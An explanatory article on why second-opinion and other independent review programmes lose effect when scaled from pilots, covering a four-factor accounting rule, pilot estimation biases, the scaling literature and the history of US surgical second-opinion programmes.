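# Why independent second-check programmes often achieve less when scaled beyond pilot sites

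## What a second-check programme does and how its effect is counted

A surgeon examines a patient and recommends a hysterectomy. A second surgeon, who had no part in the recommendation, then examines her and gives an opinion on whether she needs the operation.

A second-check programme turns that sequence into a routine. An insurer, a hospital or a government picks a class of decisions and arranges for someone independent to review each one before it takes effect, or soon after. American insurers began doing this for elective surgery (operations that can wait) in the 1970s, and hospitals later tried it for caesarean sections. Pharmacists check prescriptions similarly, and people now check the output of software. Several of these programmes did well at a carefully run first site and achieved less when others copied them widely. Explaining or forecasting that pattern requires a few fixed terms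 and a way of counting.

### The terms

The *first decision* is the judgement or output under review, whether a person or a machine made it. In surgery, it is the recommendation to operate. The *second check* is a review of that decision by a person or system that did not make it. A *pilot* is the first, closely managed version of a programme, at one site or a few. *Scale-up* means running the programme at many more sites, usually with ordinary staff and funding.

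The *disagreement rate* is the share of checked decisions that the checker does not confirm; surgical programmes call it the non-confirmation rate. The *overturn rate* is the share of checked decisions that change because of the check. It is usually lower, because patients can still have an operation after a second surgeon objects. *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a survey by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, reports that fourteen states required second opinions in 1990 under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Eight of them supplied recent disagreement rates, which ranged from 0.59 percent in Oregon to 10.6 percent in Michigan, with a mean of 4.9 percent. In Michigan, about half of the patients whose second surgeon objected had the operation anyway, so the overturn rate there was roughly 5 percent.

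Voluntary programmes encourage patients to seek a second opinion and pay for the surgery whether or not they do, while mandatory programmes require a second opinion for full insurance cover. Germany's scheme is voluntary. Since 2019, according to *Attitude toward second opinions in Germany*, people with statutory health insurance have had a right to a free, independent second opinion on a list of operations that began with hysterectomy and tonsil surgery. The Israeli study *Seeking a second medical opinion* sorts second opinions by who asks for them: the patient, the treating physician, or an insurer that imposes the review on both to hold down costs.

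The second opinion was mandatory in that patients had to obtain one, but in most of the fourteen Medicaid states they could then ignore it. Ten of the states paid nothing towards an operation if the patient skipped the second opinion. Nine paid for the operation even when the second surgeon had objected, and the other five paid only if the second surgeon agreed.

*Independence* is the degree to which the checker's errors, information and interests are separate from the first decider's. At the hearing printed as the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985), Larry Penberthy, an engineer whose cardiologist had pressed him to have a heart bypass, said that one of the five further opinions he collected came from the cardiologist's working partner. Partners, he told the senators, often share a philosophy and stand to gain from the same recommendation. This is one patient's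 account, and he had already made up his mind about bypass surgery, but the administrators of the Medicaid programmes had the same worry. Eleven of the fourteen states restricted business ties between the two physicians, and seven barred the second surgeon from performing the operation.

### The accounting rule

Of all first decisions of the kind that a programme covers, the share that the check corrects is

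c × e × d × a

Here c is *coverage*, the share of first decisions that reach the second check, and e is the share of checked decisions that are wrong. d is the chance that the checker spots an error when there is one, and a is the chance that an objection changes what is done.

The formula makes no assumption about how people behave. It divides the number of corrected errors by the number of first decisions and splits that ratio into four steps, each counted among the cases that remain after the previous one. This links each part of a programme's design to the steps it affects. Case selection sets coverage and the error share, because the rule for which decisions go to review determines both how many reach the checker and how often they are wrong. (*Case mix* means the kinds of decision that reach the checker and how often they are wrong.) Thoroughness sets d. It means how fully the checker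 re-examines the evidence rather than confirming the answer shown. Poor independence also lowers d, because a checker with the same training and blind spots will miss the same errors. Consultation sets a. It covers the discussion between the first decider and the checker, and the rule for who decides if they disagree.

An invented example shows what multiplication does.

| Term | Set by | Pilot | Scaled version | Fall |
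|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, coverage | case selection | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.1 times |
| e, share of checked decisions that are wrong | case selection | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2.5 times |
| d, chance of spotting an error | thoroughness | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| a, chance that an objection changes the decision | consultation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| Corrected per 100 first decisions | | 14.4 | 1.8 | about 8 times |

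In the pilot, all 100 decisions reach the checker. Twenty are wrong, the checker spots 16 of those, and on average 14.4 change. In the scaled version, 88 decisions reach the checker and about seven are wrong. The checker spots three or four, and fewer than two change. The number of changed decisions falls about eightfold, though no single term falls more than 2.5-fold.

A manager who looked at each term of the scaled programme separately might find nothing alarming, since coverage is still 88 percent and checkers still catch half the errors. Restoring any one term to its pilot value would not help much. With a back at 0.9 and the other terms unchanged, the programme would correct 3.2 decisions in 100. Restoring the error share would have the largest effect, but the result would be 4.4 in 100, less than a third of the pilot's. A low error share also may not be anyone's fault, because a hospital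 whose surgeons rarely recommend needless operations has fewer errors for a second surgeon to correct.

Coverage also limits how many decisions a programme can correct. Senator John Heinz, who chaired the 1985 hearing, put participation in voluntary programmes at 2 percent or less, even in those that organisers had promoted. At that level, a checker who caught every error and won every objection could correct at most 2 decisions in 100. With the pilot's values for the other three terms, the figure would be 0.3 in 100.

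The few patients who do come are unlikely to be typical. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a literature survey, cites earlier work in which better-educated patients and middle-aged women were more likely to seek a second opinion. It also cites a review in which second opinions sought by patients themselves changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 10 to 62 percent of cases, far above the Medicaid rates. The gap is partly due to definition, because a revised prognosis counts as a change in that review but would not count as a refusal to confirm surgery. But patients who already doubt their first surgeon may well have more doubtful cases, so applying such a rate to a mandatory programme would overestimate its effect.

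The four terms are not equally easy to observe. Administrative records give both coverage and the disagreement rate, but the disagreement rate combines e with d and includes the checker's own mistakes. *Second Surgical Opinion Programs: Dead or Alive?* evaluates a programme for members of a joint trust fund and their dependents. Of the 5,601 consultations it covered, 490, or 9 percent, did not confirm the operation. Insurance claims over the next two years showed no operation for 62 percent of those 490 patients, or about 5 in every 100 people checked. Some of them might have backed out anyway, so 0.62 is best read as an upper limit on a. These figures are not enough to estimate e or d. The disagreement rate would be 9 percent if 9 percent of recommendations were wrong and the checkers caught them all, or if 36 percent were wrong and the checkers missed three in four. Telling these apart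 requires re-examining a sample of cases to a higher standard, including cases that the checker confirmed.

When a designer changes one of the terms, the others change too. The three Medicaid states with the lowest disagreement rates, Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota, all refused to pay after an objection, while the five with the highest rates all paid regardless. Second surgeons may hesitate to object when their objection works as a veto, so that a higher a brings a lower d. Or first surgeons may propose fewer doubtful operations where a veto is possible, which would lower e. The eight states differed in too many other ways to settle the question. Either way, a designer who makes objections binding should not expect the disagreement rate to stay the same.

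### Deterrence and mistaken objections

The formula counts only what happens after a case reaches the checker. Two further quantities belong in the total.

One way a second-check programme works is through the *deterrence effect*, in which people change their first decisions because they know those decisions will be reviewed. The surgical literature calls this the sentinel effect. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs* attributes the success of mandatory programmes to this effect, with physicians recommending fewer operations because they know a consultant will review each one. Voluntary programmes lack the effect because surgeons whose patients almost never seek a second opinion have no reason to expect a review.

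Deterrence leaves fewer errors for checkers to catch, so a programme judged only by its catches looks less effective than it is. Suppose that without the programme surgeons would make 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and that the prospect of review leads them to hold back 10 of the wrong ones. Ninety recommendations remain, 10 of them wrong. With the pilot's values for the other terms, checkers correct 7.2 decisions, compared with 14.4 if there were no deterrence. The programme's catches have halved, but the total number of errors it prevents has risen to 17.2, including the 10 recommendations held back. The checker's log doesn't record recommendations that were never made, so deterrence can be measured only by comparing the number of first decisions with what it would have been without the programme. Even this comparison can overstate the benefit, because wary surgeons may also hold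 back operations that patients need.

The other quantity is a subtraction. Checkers make mistakes too, and some of their objections overturn decisions that were right. If f is the chance that a checker objects to a correct decision, and such objections carry the same weight as any other, the loss is c × (1 − e) × f × a. The net result is then:

net gain = deterrence effect + (c × e × d × a) − (c × (1 − e) × f × a)

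If f is 0.05 in both versions of the invented example and deterrence is left out, the pilot corrects 14.4 decisions in every 100 and wrongly overturns 3.6, for a net gain of 10.8. The scaled version corrects 1.8 and wrongly overturns 2.0, so it does slightly more harm than good, even though its checkers are no more prone to false alarms. This happens because the error share is lower. When fewer cases are wrong, a larger share of the checkers' objections are to cases that are right. Simple subtraction also treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. A serious count would give different weights to an operation wrongly cancelled and one wrongly performed.

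### Three meanings of "less effective"

People who say that a programme became less effective at scale may mean that each check catches fewer errors, that outcomes change less, or that the same money achieves less. All three are rates, so they can fall even as the programme corrects more errors in total. A pilot that handled a thousand decisions might correct 144, while a scaled version that corrects only 1.8 in 100 across a million decisions corrects about 17,600.

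Errors caught per check depend only on e and d. This yield can fall while the programme does as much good as ever, as in the deterrence example, or because first deciders improved for reasons unrelated to the programme. Commercial insurers told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the large early savings from second opinions were no longer possible because second surgeons now usually confirmed the first recommendation. That is a fall in yield, but it doesn't show whether patients were having more or fewer needless operations than before.

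Outcomes are what happens to patients, such as operations, complications and days in hospital. They also depend on coverage and on how often people act on the second opinion, so a programme can catch errors at a steady rate and change little. Michigan had the highest disagreement rate of the eight reporting states, but when it closed its programme in 1990, one reason officials gave was that half the patients with a non-confirming opinion had the surgery anyway.

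The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) surveys a practice similar to the second opinion, in which an insurer reviews a hospital admission before agreeing to pay for it. One analysis of an insurer's claims from 1984 to 1986 estimated that such review cut admissions by 13 percent, days in hospital by 11 percent and total medical spending by 6 percent. The same researchers judged this a one-time reduction that hardly affected later growth in use and costs, so the programme had a lasting effect if measured by the level of spending but not if measured by its growth rate. A study of Blue Cross insurance plans found lower admission rates under preadmission review but no change in payments per thousand members.

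Return on cost also depends on prices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each check costs $100 and each corrected decision saves $2,000. The pilot spends $10,000 on 100 checks and saves $28,800, or $2.88 for each dollar spent. The scaled version spends $8,800 on 88 checks and saves about $3,500, or 40 cents for each dollar. Coverage doesn't affect this ratio unless the programme has large fixed costs, because checking half as many cases halves both spending and savings. A voluntary programme with tiny coverage can therefore save more than it spends while leaving the overall rate of surgery almost unchanged. The return can also worsen with all four terms constant, if checkers raise their fees or the operations that patients avoid become cheaper.

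Whether a programme like Wisconsin's counts as a success can depend on whether the state wants less surgery or lower spending. An evaluation in 1981 documented savings, and one in 1985 found that the programme broke even. By 1990 university evaluators had examined two of its ten procedures. They judged that the programme was meeting its aim of fewer operations, but only one of the two procedures saved enough to justify its cost.

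Few evaluations measured enough to distinguish these meanings. Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed the literature on surgical second opinions after nearly two decades of programmes. Every study they read lacked a proper control group, a full definition of costs and outcomes, or enough time and scale to detect a change in a general population. They concluded that the value of the programmes "remains an open question".

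## How far to trust the pilot's own result

Design gaps like those Lindsey and Newhouse found, such as a missing control group, can make a pilot's effect look larger than it was. When the scaled programme then falls short of the pilot's result, part of the shortfall comes from that overestimate. Anyone forecasting results at scale has to estimate the pilot's real effect before estimating how wider use will change it.

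### How a pilot can overstate its effect

The simplest evaluation compares a hospital's figures before and after the programme starts and credits the programme with the whole difference. Suppose a hospital performed 200 hysterectomies in the year before it required second opinions and 160 in the year after. Suppose also that similar hospitals without the programme went from 200 to 180 over the same period, because a new drug had replaced some operations. The programme then accounts for only 20 of the 40 fewer operations. When an operation is becoming more common, the comparison instead understates the programme's effect, since a programme that holds a rising rate steady will seem to have done nothing. The well-known caesarean result from Mount Sinai Hospital in Chicago is a before-and-after comparison.

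Organisers often pick a hospital for a pilot because its figures look bad. Such figures are likely to improve without any intervention because of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose that hospitals' underlying caesarean rates average 20 percent, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 3 percentage points. At a hospital with 100 births a year, chance alone gives the recorded rate a standard deviation of about 4 points. Real differences between hospitals then account for 3² / (3² + 4²), or 0.36, of the variation in recorded rates. A hospital that records 30 percent, 10 points above average, therefore has an expected underlying rate of 20 + 0.36 × 10 = 23.6 percent. On average, its recorded rate will fall by 6.4 points the next year even if nobody does anything. If the hospital had 1,600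 births a year, chance variation would be only about 1 point and the expected fall would be 1 point. Organisers can avoid most of the problem by choosing sites on one year's figures and taking the baseline from another.

Hospitals that volunteer for a pilot tend to have managers who want the programme and surgeons who will listen to a colleague. Suppose a region has ten hospitals of equal size, and a second check cuts operations by 15 percent at the three keenest and by 3 percent at the other seven. A pilot at the three keenest would find a 15 percent cut, but a programme covering all ten would achieve 6.6 percent. A control group wouldn't correct for this, because 15 percent is the true effect at those three hospitals. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, argue that researchers have a reason to favour such participants even when journals don't reward large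 effects, because people who expect to benefit most are the cheapest to recruit. They cite a review in which trials of treatments for type 2 diabetes recruited more easily than trials of prevention, whose benefit is smaller and slower.

Successes also get published more often than failures. Suppose twenty hospitals each pilot a programme whose true effect is a 4 percent cut in operations, and each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 5 percentage points. An estimate then has to exceed about 9.8 percent to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results, two or three of the twenty pilots will appear, with an average effect of about 12 percent, three times the truth. This can happen even if every hospital reports its data honestly. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is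 often the one who most overestimated the prize. The exaggeration in the best-looking result grows as more teams test similar programmes.

### Six sources of change

Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, two economists and a surgeon, combine these errors and the real changes that scale brings in one framework. A programme's net effect per person is its benefit minus its cost. The scale-up effect is the average net effect across the whole population minus the net effect the pilot reported. It has six possible sources, which the table illustrates with an invented second-check programme whose pilot reported a net gain of $200 per check.

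| Source in the framework | Invented example | Change per check |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers and quality of administration | Second surgeons spend less time on each patient | −$50 |
| Participants who benefit more than most | The pilot hospitals were unusually receptive | −$60 |
| Estimation error | The pilot had a lucky year | −$40 |
| Participation costs that change with scale | A legal requirement replaces recruitment | +$10 |
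| Participants who cost less than most to recruit | The pilot hospitals volunteered | −$5 |
| Implementation costs that change with scale | One office handles all the paperwork | +$15 |
| Total | | −$130 |

The scaled programme gains $70 per check, about a third of the pilot's figure. Hurried reviews account for only $50 of the fall. The pilot's receptive hospitals, luck and cheap recruitment account for $105, which would have been lost even if every new site had run the programme exactly as the pilot did. Savings from size offset $25 of these losses.

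Under the framework, the total need not be negative. Costs per school fell when American states built up local training for a school behaviour programme. An effect can also be larger at scale than in the pilot if the pilot's control group shared in the benefit. In one preschool trial that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe, children in the control group gained more than half a standard deviation in cognitive test scores from living near children who attended. A second-check pilot could similarly understate the deterrence effect if surgeons work at both the pilot hospital and the comparison hospital, because the prospect of review may make them more cautious at both.

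This is a theoretical model, and the paper doesn't estimate how large any of the six terms usually is. It also assumes that governments take published results at face value. A later paper, *A Simple Rational Expectations Model of the Voltage Effect*, drops that assumption and still predicts smaller effects at scale, mainly because some parties know things that others don't. So even a government that reads results sceptically may be disappointed if only the researchers know how they chose the pilot sites.

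### The chance that a positive finding is true

A pilot can also report an effect when the programme has none. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues use a formula for the probability that a statistically significant finding is true:

probability true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + significance level × (1 − prior))

The prior is the share of similar programmes that work, as estimated before the pilot. Power is the chance that the pilot would detect a real effect, and the significance level is the chance that it would show an effect when none exists.

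Suppose one second-check design in ten works, the pilot has a power of 0.5, and the significance level is 0.05. Of 1,000 such designs, 100 work and 50 of those produce a significant result, while 45 of the 900 that don't work produce one by chance. A design with a significant pilot result therefore has a 53 percent probability of working (50 / 95). If an independent team repeats the pilot and also finds an effect, the probability rises to 92 percent, and a second successful repeat raises it to 99 percent. If the first repeat finds no effect, the probability falls from 53 to 37 percent. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind propose that governments wait for at least 95 percent before acting, which in this case means two successful replications. They admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

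People often mistake the significance level for the chance that the finding is false. Al-Ubaydli and List discuss D.A.R.E., an American programme to keep schoolchildren off drugs, in *Will It Scale?* (Issues in Science and Technology). The programme expanded after a Honolulu study reported a 2 percent chance of a false positive, but later studies found that it didn't work. With the same prior and power as above, a significance level of 0.02 still leaves a 26 percent chance that the finding is false.

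The formula also assumes that only chance can produce a false positive. An uncontrolled pilot at a hospital chosen for its bad figures will produce one far more than 5 percent of the time. If the true false-positive rate is 30 percent, the probability in the worked case drops from 53 to 16 percent. Successes from repeating the same design at other hospitals with bad figures shouldn't count as independent, because they share the same flaw.

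### Do 50 to 90 percent of results weaken at scale?

*The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* (List, 2026) cites List's own 2022 book, *The Voltage Effect*, for an estimate that 50 to 90 percent of results across disciplines will "lose voltage" at scale, meaning their benefits shrink relative to their costs. *Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy ‘voltage drops’*, an Australian National University summary of a 2024 paper by List, attributes the same range to new evidence from the university but gives no data.

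The range probably comes from failure rates that Straight Talk on Evidence, a group that reviews trials of social programmes, collected from four fields. This link is a guess based on how closely the figures match.

| Field | What the reviewers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Trials at Google and Microsoft, out of 13,000, with no significant effect | 80 to 90 percent |
| Medicine | Positive early results that more definitive trials overturned | 50 to 80 percent |
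| Education | Interventions, out of 90 in federally commissioned trials, with weak or no effects | close to 90 percent |
| Job training | Interventions in Department of Labor trials with weak or no effects | about 75 percent |

If this is the source, it supports the claim poorly. The figures for business, education and job training show how many ideas failed rigorous tests, but they don't compare a pilot with a later, larger version of the same programme. The medical figure comes closer, since it follows the same treatment from an early study to a better one. But the later study is still a trial under controlled conditions, so the figure mostly shows how often early evidence misleads, and is little guide to what happens when ordinary hospitals adopt a treatment. 80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don’t work?* traces a related claim, that perhaps 75 percent or more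 of rigorously evaluated social programmes have small or no effects, to an estimate that David Anderson of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy made on a blog in 2008. The same coalition counted the education trials in the table, so the two figures are not independent.

The lower end of List's range would not be surprising even if no programme weakened. If a programme kept exactly the same effect at every site, a second measurement would still come out below the first about half the time, and more often if people had noticed the programme because its first result was high. The range also does not give the size of the loss, which a forecaster needs. A programme that keeps 95 percent of its effect and one that keeps none both count as having lost voltage. Collins (2023), in *John List's The Voltage Effect*, complains more broadly that List built his reputation by answering claims with experiments,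 but rests his general claims about scaling on his own experience.

### Measured comparisons

Better evidence comes from studies that measured effects in both small and large programmes, though none of it concerns second checks. The broadest is a meta-analysis by the economist Eva Vivalt, which pooled results from more than 600 papers on 20 types of development programme. Bob Cull and David McKenzie summarise it in the World Bank's *Implementing successful small interventions at a large scale is hard*. Larger studies found smaller effects, and government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. Both patterns are consistent with a real loss at scale. But the link between size and effect would also appear if journals rejected small studies with weak results, because a small study needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance.

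Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos made a similar comparison for nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation words or presents a choice. They found smaller average effects in trials by government units than in academic papers, and attributed much of the gap to selective publication. If so, the academic averages were too high before any government tried to match them. Forecasters can also be too hopeful that an organisation will adopt a tested change. Collins, in *Scaling*, quotes a study of American cities in which both experts and practitioners overestimated how far cities would act on trial results. Cities found it easier to keep a change to an existing letter than to start sending a new one.

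Hunt Allcott's work on American electricity-saving programmes examines how sites were chosen. The World Bank economists report that the power company started where it thought customers would save most, and that the programme had much smaller effects in new areas. The lesson applies fairly directly to second checks. If an insurer starts with the hospitals that have the most doubtful operations, the share of checked decisions that are wrong will fall as more hospitals join.

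The World Bank summary describes two further cases in which the same programme was studied as it grew. In Kenya, an international charity hired teachers on fixed-term contracts and test scores rose significantly. The government then offered identical contracts, but they had no effect, partly because teachers' unions resisted them. This is strong evidence of a real loss of effect, since the written terms were the same both times. In Bangladesh, small grants and interest-free loans persuaded poor farm workers to migrate to cities for work in the lean season, and their incomes rose. A charity expanded the scheme to more than 150,000 households in 2017, but it no longer increased migration and the charity closed it. The eligibility rules were loosened during the expansion, so many of the new households may not have been short of credit.

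### Shrinking the pilot's estimate

Collins points out in his review that when people pick the most promising of many results, simple statistical methods can correct for the exaggeration. The usual method is to shrink the pilot's estimate towards the average for similar programmes, which forecasters call the *reference class*:

shrunken estimate = w × pilot's estimate + (1 − w) × reference-class average

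w = V / (V + s²)

V is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of true effects across the reference class, and s is the standard error of the pilot's estimate. The weight w is the same ratio that gave 0.36 in the example of the hospital with the high caesarean rate. The adjusted estimate stays close to the pilot's own result when the pilot is precise or when true effects vary widely across the class.

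Suppose a pilot reports a 30 percent cut in operations, with a standard error of 10 points. Similar programmes average an 8 percent cut, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 6 points. The pilot's result gets a weight of 36 / (36 + 100), or about 0.26, so the shrunken estimate is 0.26 × 30 + 0.74 × 8, or about 14 percent. Its 95 percent range is roughly 4 to 24 percent. If a larger pilot reported the same cut with a standard error of 4 points, its weight would be 0.69 and the estimate would be 23 percent.

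Shrinkage corrects for luck, so a forecaster should remove any known bias first. If operations at comparison hospitals fell by 10 percentage points over the same period, the pilot's own effect was about 20 percent, and the shrunken estimate becomes 11 percent. The reference class can also be biased. An average taken only from published successes will be too high, which raises the estimate. In the example with the 30 percent pilot, lowering the class average from 8 to 2 percent lowers the estimate from 14 to 9 percent. There are few controlled studies of second-check programmes, so a forecaster who has to guess the class average should try more than one value and report how much the estimate changes.

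The result estimates the true effect of a programme like the pilot under the pilot's conditions. An estimate for a larger programme must also account for changes in case mix, thoroughness and consultation, which usually reduce the effect but occasionally increase it.

### Can better design prevent the drop?

Many people who work on scaling would object to treating the drop as inevitable. In their view, programmes lose their effect because the people who expand them leave out what made them work, and better planning could prevent it.

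A pilot's result may be sound even when the wider programme achieves less. In Jamaica, home visits to encourage play and learning had large benefits for a group of under 70 children. *Scaling Programs Effectively*, from the Center for Global Development, reports that the effect fell by more than two-thirds when a version reached 700 children in Colombia, and fell further among 70,000 in Peru. Differences in measurement and in which families the studies counted may explain part of this, but weaker training and supervision of the visitors looks like the main cause. Tennessee's class-size programme is a clearer example. After a trial of small classes had good results, the state funded its poorest districts to reduce their class sizes too. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that the average class size in those districts fell only from 26 to 25, and test scores didn't improve. With so small a reduction,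 the wider programme can't show whether small classes work at scale.

List calls his remedy *option C thinking*. An ordinary trial compares no programme (A) with the programme at its best (B). As he explains in VoxDev's *Scaling policy ideas in developing countries* (2025), option C adds a version with the staff and limits the programme would face at scale. A second-check pilot designed this way might send some patients to hand-picked specialists with an hour for each case, and others to ordinary surgeons on the standard fee. If the specialists cut operations by 15 percent and the ordinary surgeons by 6 percent, a forecast of the programme's effect at scale would start from 6 percent.

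List's main example is a preschool that he and colleagues opened in Chicago Heights, a poor community near Chicago. They hired 30 teachers the way the local district would have, so that the results wouldn't depend on exceptional staff. In an interview with the University of Chicago, he conceded that this suited a programme meant to spread from city to city, but not one meant to grow within a single city. A programme that needed 30,000 teachers in one area would have to pay much more or accept weaker ones, and the preschool didn't test either. A mandatory second-opinion programme has the same problem if it needs most of the surgeons in a state to act as checkers.

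Al-Ubaydli and List acknowledge in Issues in Science and Technology that option C trials cost more at the outset, and that the higher price may favour famous professors at elite institutions. They still think the trials are worth the money, since scaling a programme that doesn't work can cost far more. Their 2024 article relies on argument and individual examples, as does List's 2025 article. *Using AI to Generate Option C Scaling Ideas*, by Fatchen, List and Pagnotta, makes such trials easier to plan by using AI to suggest versions worth testing, with early education as a case study. List's 2026 paper builds the idea into a formal model and finds broad support for its mechanisms in recent studies. Evidence that the mechanisms exist doesn't show that the remedy works, however. To test that, someone would need to follow two sets of programmes to full scale, one piloted the usual way and one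 with option C, and compare how much of the effect each kept.

Even a successful option C pilot would prevent only some kinds of drop in effect when the programme expands. If ordinary surgeons can't carry out the review, the pilot can lead designers to simplify it, which improves the programme itself. But hospitals whose surgeons already recommend few needless operations have few wrong decisions to correct, and a pilot can't change that. Including those hospitals in the pilot would lower the reported effect, bringing it closer to what the full programme will achieve, and an insurer might then decide not to extend the check to them at all.

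## Case selection in American surgical second-opinion programmes

In 1972 Eugene McCarthy, a physician at Cornell University's medical centre in New York, set up a second-opinion programme with a health fund run jointly by a union and employers. Two years later he published results for 1,356 patients whose surgeons had recommended an operation. Second surgeons did not confirm about 24 percent of the recommendations. Other insurers and state governments copied the idea over the next two decades, but most of the state programmes had far lower non-confirmation rates. Much of the difference arose because their second surgeons saw different patients and different operations, though payment rules and the programmes' own success may also have lowered the rate.

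### The New York figures

The patients in the 1974 paper were self-selected, and people who doubt their surgeon's advice are the most likely to seek another opinion. The HHS Office of Inspector General later gave a different rate for the same programme, 18.7 percent, along with savings of $2.63 for every dollar spent, and dated both figures to 1974. That date looks wrong. In 1985 the Inspector General, Richard Kusserow, showed the Senate Special Committee on Aging a chart that attributed the $2.63 to a study published in 1981 and covering eight years of the programme, which was only two years old in 1974. At the same hearing Senator Charles Grassley cited the eight-year study for a rate of up to 18 percent among patients who were required to get a second opinion. The 18.7 percent therefore probably comes from the longer study, in which case the two rates describe different groups of patients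 and could both be right.

McCarthy told the senators that a third of the $2.63 benefit came from productivity, since people who avoid an operation miss less work. Medical savings alone, the figure that matters to an insurer, were therefore about $1.75 per dollar.

In January 1976 a House subcommittee extrapolated the New York results to the whole country. It estimated that American surgeons had performed 2.4 million unnecessary operations in 1974, causing 11,900 deaths and costing $4 billion. This kind of extrapolation multiplies the number of operations nationwide by the share that second surgeons did not confirm. It assumes that patients who get second opinions resemble everyone else facing surgery, and that the second surgeon is right whenever the two disagree. Norman Harberger, an executive whose company required second opinions, warned the Senate Special Committee on Aging against the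 second assumption. He thought a disagreement showed only that competent doctors differed about the treatment, which was still useful for the patient to know.

The total depends heavily on the first assumption. Mandatory state programmes later averaged a disagreement rate of 4.9 percent. If the subcommittee had used that rate, its estimate of 2.4 million would have fallen to about 630,000 (if the original rate is taken as 18.7 percent) or 490,000 (if it is taken as 24 percent). These figures show how far a national estimate can depend on which patients saw a second surgeon. They are not better estimates of needless surgery in 1974, because surgeons may have become more careful by the time the states reported.

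### Voluntary programmes in Medicare

The subcommittee wanted independent second opinions for Medicaid and for Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. The federal health department responded in 1977 with a voluntary national programme, a telephone hotline and a publicity campaign. In 1978 it added demonstrations in New York and Michigan that made second opinions free to Medicare patients. *Medicare Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Friedlob, 1982) examined for Congress whether removing the patient's share of the cost was worthwhile.

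Very few patients took up the offer of a second opinion. Kusserow told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that the New York demonstration provided 1,763 second opinions in a year when 142,000 Medicare patients there had surgery, or 1.2 percent. Michigan's provided 116, against about 44,000 operations, or 0.3 percent. The department estimated early on that voluntary programmes reduced surgery by 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Abt Associates, a research firm that evaluated the demonstrations under a government contract, later put the reduction at 0.04 percent.

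Evidently, neither price nor a lack of interest was the main obstacle. James Scott of the Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, testified that about 20 percent of New York beneficiaries who were advised to have surgery were finding second opinions by themselves, while only 2 percent went through the demonstration. Patients also worried about offending their doctors. McCarthy said that at least half of the patients in mandatory programmes asked the organisers not to tell their own physician about the second opinion. One argument for making second opinions compulsory, even if patients remain free to ignore them, is that patients can then get one without seeming to distrust their doctors.

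The best evidence on self-selection comes from McCarthy's group, which studied both voluntary and mandatory programmes. In a voluntary programme for Michigan car workers between 1975 and 1982, second surgeons did not confirm the need for 30 percent of operations, compared with 14 to 18 percent in mandatory programmes. The patients differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that self-selection can roughly double the disagreement rate.

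Voluntary programmes nonetheless produced far fewer objections in total. McCarthy put their uptake at 1 to 3 percent of eligible patients. At 2 percent uptake, a 30 percent disagreement rate gives 0.6 objections for every 100 people facing surgery, while a mandatory programme with full coverage and a 16 percent rate gives 16. The car workers' programme still returned $3 for each dollar because it paid for only a few, well-chosen checks, but with so few it would have done little to reduce surgery in Michigan.

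Self-selection also complicates comparisons of what patients do afterwards. The review *Second opinions for spinal surgery* includes one service that patients approached themselves. A year later, 44 percent of those who had received a second opinion had undergone surgery, compared with 75 percent of those who had not. The advice may explain some of that gap, but patients who seek a second opinion in the hope of avoiding a back operation are less likely to have the operation whatever the second surgeon thinks.

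### Mandatory programmes and the savings estimates

Massachusetts started the first mandatory second-opinion programme for Medicaid patients in 1976. Early evaluations of the state programmes were favourable. Michigan's social services department found a drop of about 35 percent in the seven operations it reviewed. Wisconsin's health department claimed a 33 percent drop in surgery and $22 saved for every dollar spent. In Massachusetts, two independent evaluations found reductions of around 20 percent.

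On this evidence, the HHS Office of Inspector General advised the government in 1983 to require second opinions throughout Medicare and Medicaid, and estimated savings of $157 million a year. Kusserow told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that about $60 million would come from Medicaid and $90 million from Medicare, for nine operations. The Medicare figure was extrapolated, since Medicare had never run a mandatory programme. Senator Heinz opened the same hearing with the committee staff's estimate that cutting unnecessary surgery in nine procedures would save Medicare up to $1 billion a year. Both estimates came from supporters of the policy, and the elevenfold gap between their Medicare figures suggests that neither was based on much data.

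Scott opposed the mandate. He said that the Massachusetts programme's own evaluators had warned that it might work differently for other patients. Many Medicaid patients are young, and they often have different operations from older people. He also expected peer review organisations, which Congress had created in 1982 to monitor Medicare's hospital care, to deter needless surgery just as well. When Heinz asked for figures, Scott offered what he hoped was a carefully reasoned analysis "without any numbers". Still, his point that results may not transfer between populations was sound, and the savings estimates did not address it.

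The agency changed its mind in 1986 and proposed that every state Medicaid programme require second opinions for ten common operations, unless the state already had another review system that worked. Congress delayed the rule until the agency had reported on the subject, and in 1990 the agency tentatively abandoned it. By then the HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with dropping the rule. It maintained that the evidence in 1986 had justified a national requirement, but only three of the fourteen states with programmes had evaluated them recently, and their results conflicted. Thirty-four other states relied on an administrative review before treatment. Of these, 22 had considered mandatory second opinions, but only two still planned to introduce them.

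### Why the states' disagreement rates differed

Patients in a mandatory programme cannot choose whether to seek a second opinion, but officials still select cases when they decide which operations to cover. Kusserow told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that the first states chose operations partly by how often they expected second surgeons to object. The HHS Office of Inspector General found in 1990 that states could cover different operations, and their lists ranged from two operations in Washington to every elective inpatient operation in Oregon. The other thirteen states covered a median of ten.

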